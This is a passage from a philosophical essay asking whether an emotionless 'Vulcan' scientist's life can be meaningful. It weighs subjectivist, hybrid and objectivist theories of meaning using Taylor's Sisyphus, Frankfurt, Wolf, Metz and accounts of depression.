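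A man might make reproduction his purpose and donate sperm to every clinic that would take it, to have as many descendants as possible. Glow-worms also pass on their genes, so any meaning this gave his life would have to come from his wanting the descendants or from the worth of their lives. A critic of the necessity claim therefore can't establish that the biologist's life has a point just by showing that some other mechanism guides her as effectively as emotions guide people. Emotions also don't give human lives a point just by doing what they evolved to do.

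### Wanting to roll the stone

Theories of meaning in life differ over whether a person has to care about what she does. According to *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in life*, objectivists think something can add meaning to her life even if she doesn't care about it at all. Pure subjectivists think caring about it in a suitable way is enough, and hybrid theories require both caring and objective value.

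Taylor gives the best-known argument for subjectivism. He imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that gives him an irresistible urge to roll stones. The stone still rolls back every time, so his work achieves nothing. But Sisyphus now wants to do what he has to do, and the gods have promised that he can do it for ever.

Taylor admits that Sisyphus's work would have a point in another sense if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful, lasting temple. But once he had finished the temple, Sisyphus would have nothing to do for eternity except look at it, which Taylor thinks would be infinitely boring. Taylor concludes that the meaning worth having comes from people's own will to do what they are doing.

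The biologist's work has the same kind of point that the temple would have, because it ends in a lasting achievement. Taylor's complaint about the temple doesn't apply to her, because a Vulcan can't get bored, even by looking at a map of a malaria-free world for eternity. Whether her life also has the kind of meaning that Taylor prefers depends on whether she can want things. She can if Chalmers is right that judging something important can amount to desiring it, but not if Smithies is right that desire requires pleasure at the thought of what one desires.

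Taylor's account of Sisyphus suggests that wanting matters more to Taylor than enjoyment does. Rolling a stone satisfies his Sisyphus only for a moment, and as soon as it reaches the top, he is restless to roll the next one. That sounds more like Berridge's "wanting" than like pleasure, though Taylor also says it seems to Sisyphus that he has entered heaven. Taylor thinks that even the glow-worms' endless activity has a meaning if we can view it from within, because it is what they have the will to do. If a blind worm's life can have meaning in this way, it would be strange to deny that the biologist's life can too.

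Taylor's view makes meaning too easy to achieve. The gods have put Sisyphus in much the same condition as Radioman, who has an urge to turn on radios. If an urge is enough, Radioman could have a deeply meaningful life turning on radios in an electronics shop. In *The Meaning of Life (III)*, Taylor took the more demanding view that only creative lives are meaningful. The biologist would probably meet this standard, since designing a vaccine takes a lot of invention, but Sisyphus would not, however much he loved his stone.

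### Caring as a matter of the will

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. Someone may want to flick a crumb off the table but not mind if the desire goes away before they act on it. When people care about something, they want to go on wanting it. They regard losing interest as a lapse and are ready to try to revive the desire if it fades.

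Frankfurt thinks love is a kind of caring that people can't help. It is a concern for the good of a particular person or thing, for its own sake, and nothing else can take the place of what one loves. He says that strong feelings naturally tend to go with love, because so much is at stake, but that they aren't part of it. He describes its essence as "not affective or cognitive, but strictly volitional", and a review of his book *The Reasons of Love* quotes him as calling love "a configuration of the will".

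The biologist could care about her vaccine in this sense. Suppose that after 12 years her funding runs out, a cosmetics company offers her a job, and she notices she is thinking about malaria less. She works in a clinic for a month to strengthen her resolve, because she thinks she would be failing if she let the project go. If no offer could make her abandon it, she might even count as loving it. Metz reports that Frankfurt takes a life to be meaningful exactly to the extent that the person cares about or loves something. On that view, her life would be meaningful.

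Frankfurt can also answer the worry that a motive without pleasure is only a compulsion. People with an addiction may be unable to resist it, but they give in against their will. Lovers can't help loving either, but they do so wholeheartedly. A Vulcan could be wholehearted about her aims in the same way without being pleased with them.

But Radioman is a problem for Frankfurt too. Suppose he also wants to go on wanting to turn on radios, and leaves them around the house to maintain the urge. By Frankfurt's definition he now cares about turning them on, but it is hard to see how adding a second pointless disposition gives either one a point. Frankfurt can't object that radios aren't worth caring about, because he thinks nothing inherently is. Someone who accepts the necessity claim will say that Radioman still lacks feeling, but he also lacks a worthwhile aim, which the biologist has.

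Elster said creatures without emotions would have no reason to live. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought people's projects give them a reason to live, which would help the biologist. Frankfurt replies that this is true only of seriously depressed people. In his view, others look for worthwhile projects because they already intend to go on living and would rather not be bored. They love life, presumably because of natural selection, but loving life doesn't mean especially enjoying it.

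If love is a matter of the will, a Vulcan could love her life too. But if her makers or ancestors hadn't given her this love, Williams's account would be true of her. She would have a reason to stay alive for as long as the vaccine depended on her. Once malaria was gone, she would need a new project, and Elster might then be right about her retirement.

### Whether the work has to attract her

The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, holds that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". People have to love something worth loving and engage with it actively. So it isn't enough to love doing crossword puzzles all day, or to do something valuable without caring about it. Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's stone happens to scare off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby town. If he doesn't know or care about the town, this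 seems to add no meaning to his life.

The biologist is very different from this Sisyphus because she saves lives on purpose. She is closer to other people Wolf describes, such as a conscripted soldier and an assembly-line worker, who know their work is valuable but can't identify with it or take pride in it. Wolf thinks they could reasonably feel that their lives lack meaning. But these people are alienated from their work, and some feel trapped, while the biologist chose hers and has never wished to be anywhere else. The soldier's case is good evidence that people who are miserable can find little meaning in doing something valuable. It is weaker evidence about someone whose work makes her neither miserable nor pleased.

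Responding to Wolf's lectures, published as *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the philosopher Robert Adams questioned whether meaning has to involve feeling good. He discussed Claus von Stauffenberg, who tried to kill Hitler and overthrow the Nazi government in July 1944. Someone who spoke to Stauffenberg on the evening of the attempt, when he knew it had failed, thought he looked "indescribably sad". Adams argues that even if Stauffenberg had been so depressed that he thought his life was meaningless, he would have been wrong. Adams thinks that loving something and acting coherently out of that love may be enough for meaning.

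Stauffenberg's case shows that a life can be meaningful without feeling meaningful at the end. But unlike a Vulcan, he had emotions. He loved his country and loathed what the Nazis had done in its name.

Wolf largely accepts Adams's criticism. She agrees that meaningful lives needn't all share one feeling, and that raising a child or writing a book includes long periods of boredom and frustration. But she still thinks that a person's attachment to what they do has to be "qualitatively positive". If this means that the attachment has to feel good in some way, Vulcans can't have it. In a footnote, however, she calls a proposal by Anabella Zagura promising. According to Zagura, valuing something is a commitment to seeing it as valuable, and people need to be able to value things in this way to live meaningful lives. The biologist seems capable of such a commitment, so her life could be meaningful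 according to a slightly modified version of Wolf's theory.

### Whether achievement is enough

Some objectivists, mainly consequentialists, think that how people feel about their achievements affects the meaning of their lives only indirectly, because people tend to work harder at what they like. On this view, the biologist's life is one of the most meaningful ever lived.

Metz and Robert Audi take a more moderate position. Metz imagines a Mother Teresa who finds her charity work boring and feels alienated from it. Her life might still be somewhat meaningful because of the good she does, but it would be more meaningful if she were proud of the work or identified with it. This implies that the biologist's life has a good deal of meaning, but less than the life of an otherwise identical scientist who wept when the trial results came in.

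If only results mattered, too many lives would count as meaningful. In 1796, Edward Jenner took the material for his first smallpox vaccination from a milkmaid who had caught cowpox from a cow called Blossom. Blossom did more for humanity than most people do, but it would be silly to say that this made her life meaningful. Objectivists can avoid this result by requiring agency, so that choices and intentions also count. Metz gives the example of someone who takes an axe from a madman, which seems admirable until we learn that they only wanted to steal an axe. The biologist meets this requirement because she understands what malaria does to people and is trying to stop it.

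Metz also suggests that volunteering for eternal boredom so that other people could escape it might be a meaningful sacrifice. Suppose a researcher agrees to an operation that removes all her feelings because she can't finish a vaccine any other way. Most people would admire her decision, and it would be odd to say that her work became meaningless when she woke up. Someone who accepts the necessity claim could reply that her later years get their meaning from the compassion that led her to volunteer. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that an act can have meaning when the person performing it feels nothing.

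### The contented Sisyphus

Taylor's contented Sisyphus is the biologist's opposite, at least if we suppose that he enjoys every minute of his work as well as wanting to do it. The theories give different verdicts on the two:

| What gives life meaning | The Vulcan biologist | The contented Sisyphus |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting what one does | Meaningful if she can have desires | Meaningful |
| Caring, as a matter of the will | Meaningful | Meaningful if he stands behind his urge |
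| Being attracted to something worthwhile | Not meaningful if attraction has to feel good | Not meaningful |
| Worthwhile achievement | Meaningful, though perhaps less so without feeling | Not meaningful |

Wolf thinks the substance in Sisyphus's veins may even have made him worse off in one respect. She sees only two ways anybody could find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either Sisyphus is deluded and sees something in it that isn't there, or the gods have dulled his mind so that he can't notice how futile it is. But it seems he could also enjoy the work with a clear head. Some people love running on treadmills, even though they know they aren't getting anywhere. It would still be sad if Sisyphus never did anything else.

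If Sisyphus's life is still meaningless, feeling isn't enough for meaning. It could still be necessary, as it is in Wolf's original theory. But that conclusion is a problem for the view that emotions are the source of all value. On the simplest version of that view, rolling the stone is as worthwhile as anything could be, because Sisyphus loves it so much. Anyone who still finds it pointless is judging it by a standard that doesn't come from his feelings, and by such a standard the vaccine might be worth making even if its maker feels nothing.

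A parent choosing one of these lives for a daughter might well pick the life with the stone, because it would at least be enjoyable, while someone looking for a life to write about would pick the biologist's. The parent is thinking mostly about well-being, which may explain why the biologist's life can seem admirable but not worth wanting for oneself.

### When the world loses significance

Some of the best evidence for the necessity claim comes from people with depression, who often say that nothing matters any more. In *A Confession*, Tolstoy recalls thinking about his estate in Samara and asking himself what it would matter if he had more land. He imagined becoming more famous than Shakespeare and asked the same question. He had no answer, and thought that if a fairy had offered him a wish, he would not have known what to ask for. Land and fame had stopped attracting him, though he had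 learned nothing new about either.

The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe, in *Experiences of Depression* (2015), argues that such changes go deeper than a low mood. He thinks people normally have a background feeling that the things around them could matter. A letter on the doormat might be good news, and an empty afternoon could be a chance to do something. In severe depression, this sense of possibility shrinks or disappears. People may then find nothing significant and be unable to imagine that anything could ever be significant again.

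These descriptions fit what William James expected of a world without emotion. They also count against the idea that judgement alone can make things matter to human beings. A depressed father can sincerely say that his children are the most important thing in his life and still find that nothing about them moves him. If he could make them matter to him again just by judging them important, he would.

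But depression changes much more than feeling. The father may also have lost his drive and his hope, and may think he is no use to anyone. The Vulcan biologist also feels no joy, but she goes to the laboratory every morning because she judges that the vaccine is important. His sense that nothing matters might arise because his judgements no longer move him, and in that case she needn't share it.

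Tolstoy also had an argument that life is meaningless, which further complicates his case. As Metz summarises it, life can be meaningful only if something is worth doing, and nothing is worth doing unless it makes a permanent difference, which requires immortality. By this reasoning the biologist's vaccine is pointless, since everyone it saves will die of something else. That is very hard to believe, and critics reply that preventing suffering is worthwhile even if everybody involved is mortal. But Tolstoy had always known that he would die, so a change in his feelings probably made the argument so convincing to him. If instead the argument itself took the meaning from his life, his case is evidence that a judgement can do so.

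The most important limit on this evidence is that depressed people often suffer from the loss of significance. They remember when things mattered to them, or at least sense that something is missing. Albert Camus wrote, in a passage included in *The Reading Selection from Le Mythe de Sisyphe*, that the myth of Sisyphus is tragic because its hero is conscious. But knowing that a task is futile torments only someone who minds. A Vulcan could understand that her task would never end without being upset by it. If she had never had emotions, she wouldn't long for them either. So the despair people feel when things stop mattering to them is poor evidence of what life would be like for her.

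She might still be missing out, as a person who has never heard music is missing out without feeling deprived. Yetter Chappell suggests in *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* that even if nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad in itself, that lack could be bad for her compared with the life she might have had. He thinks we would have strong moral reasons to give her the capacity for feeling if we could. If he is right, a Vulcan's life is much poorer than it could be. But an architect who had never heard music could still design a good hospital, and the biologist's patients would have no reason to think her work pointless.
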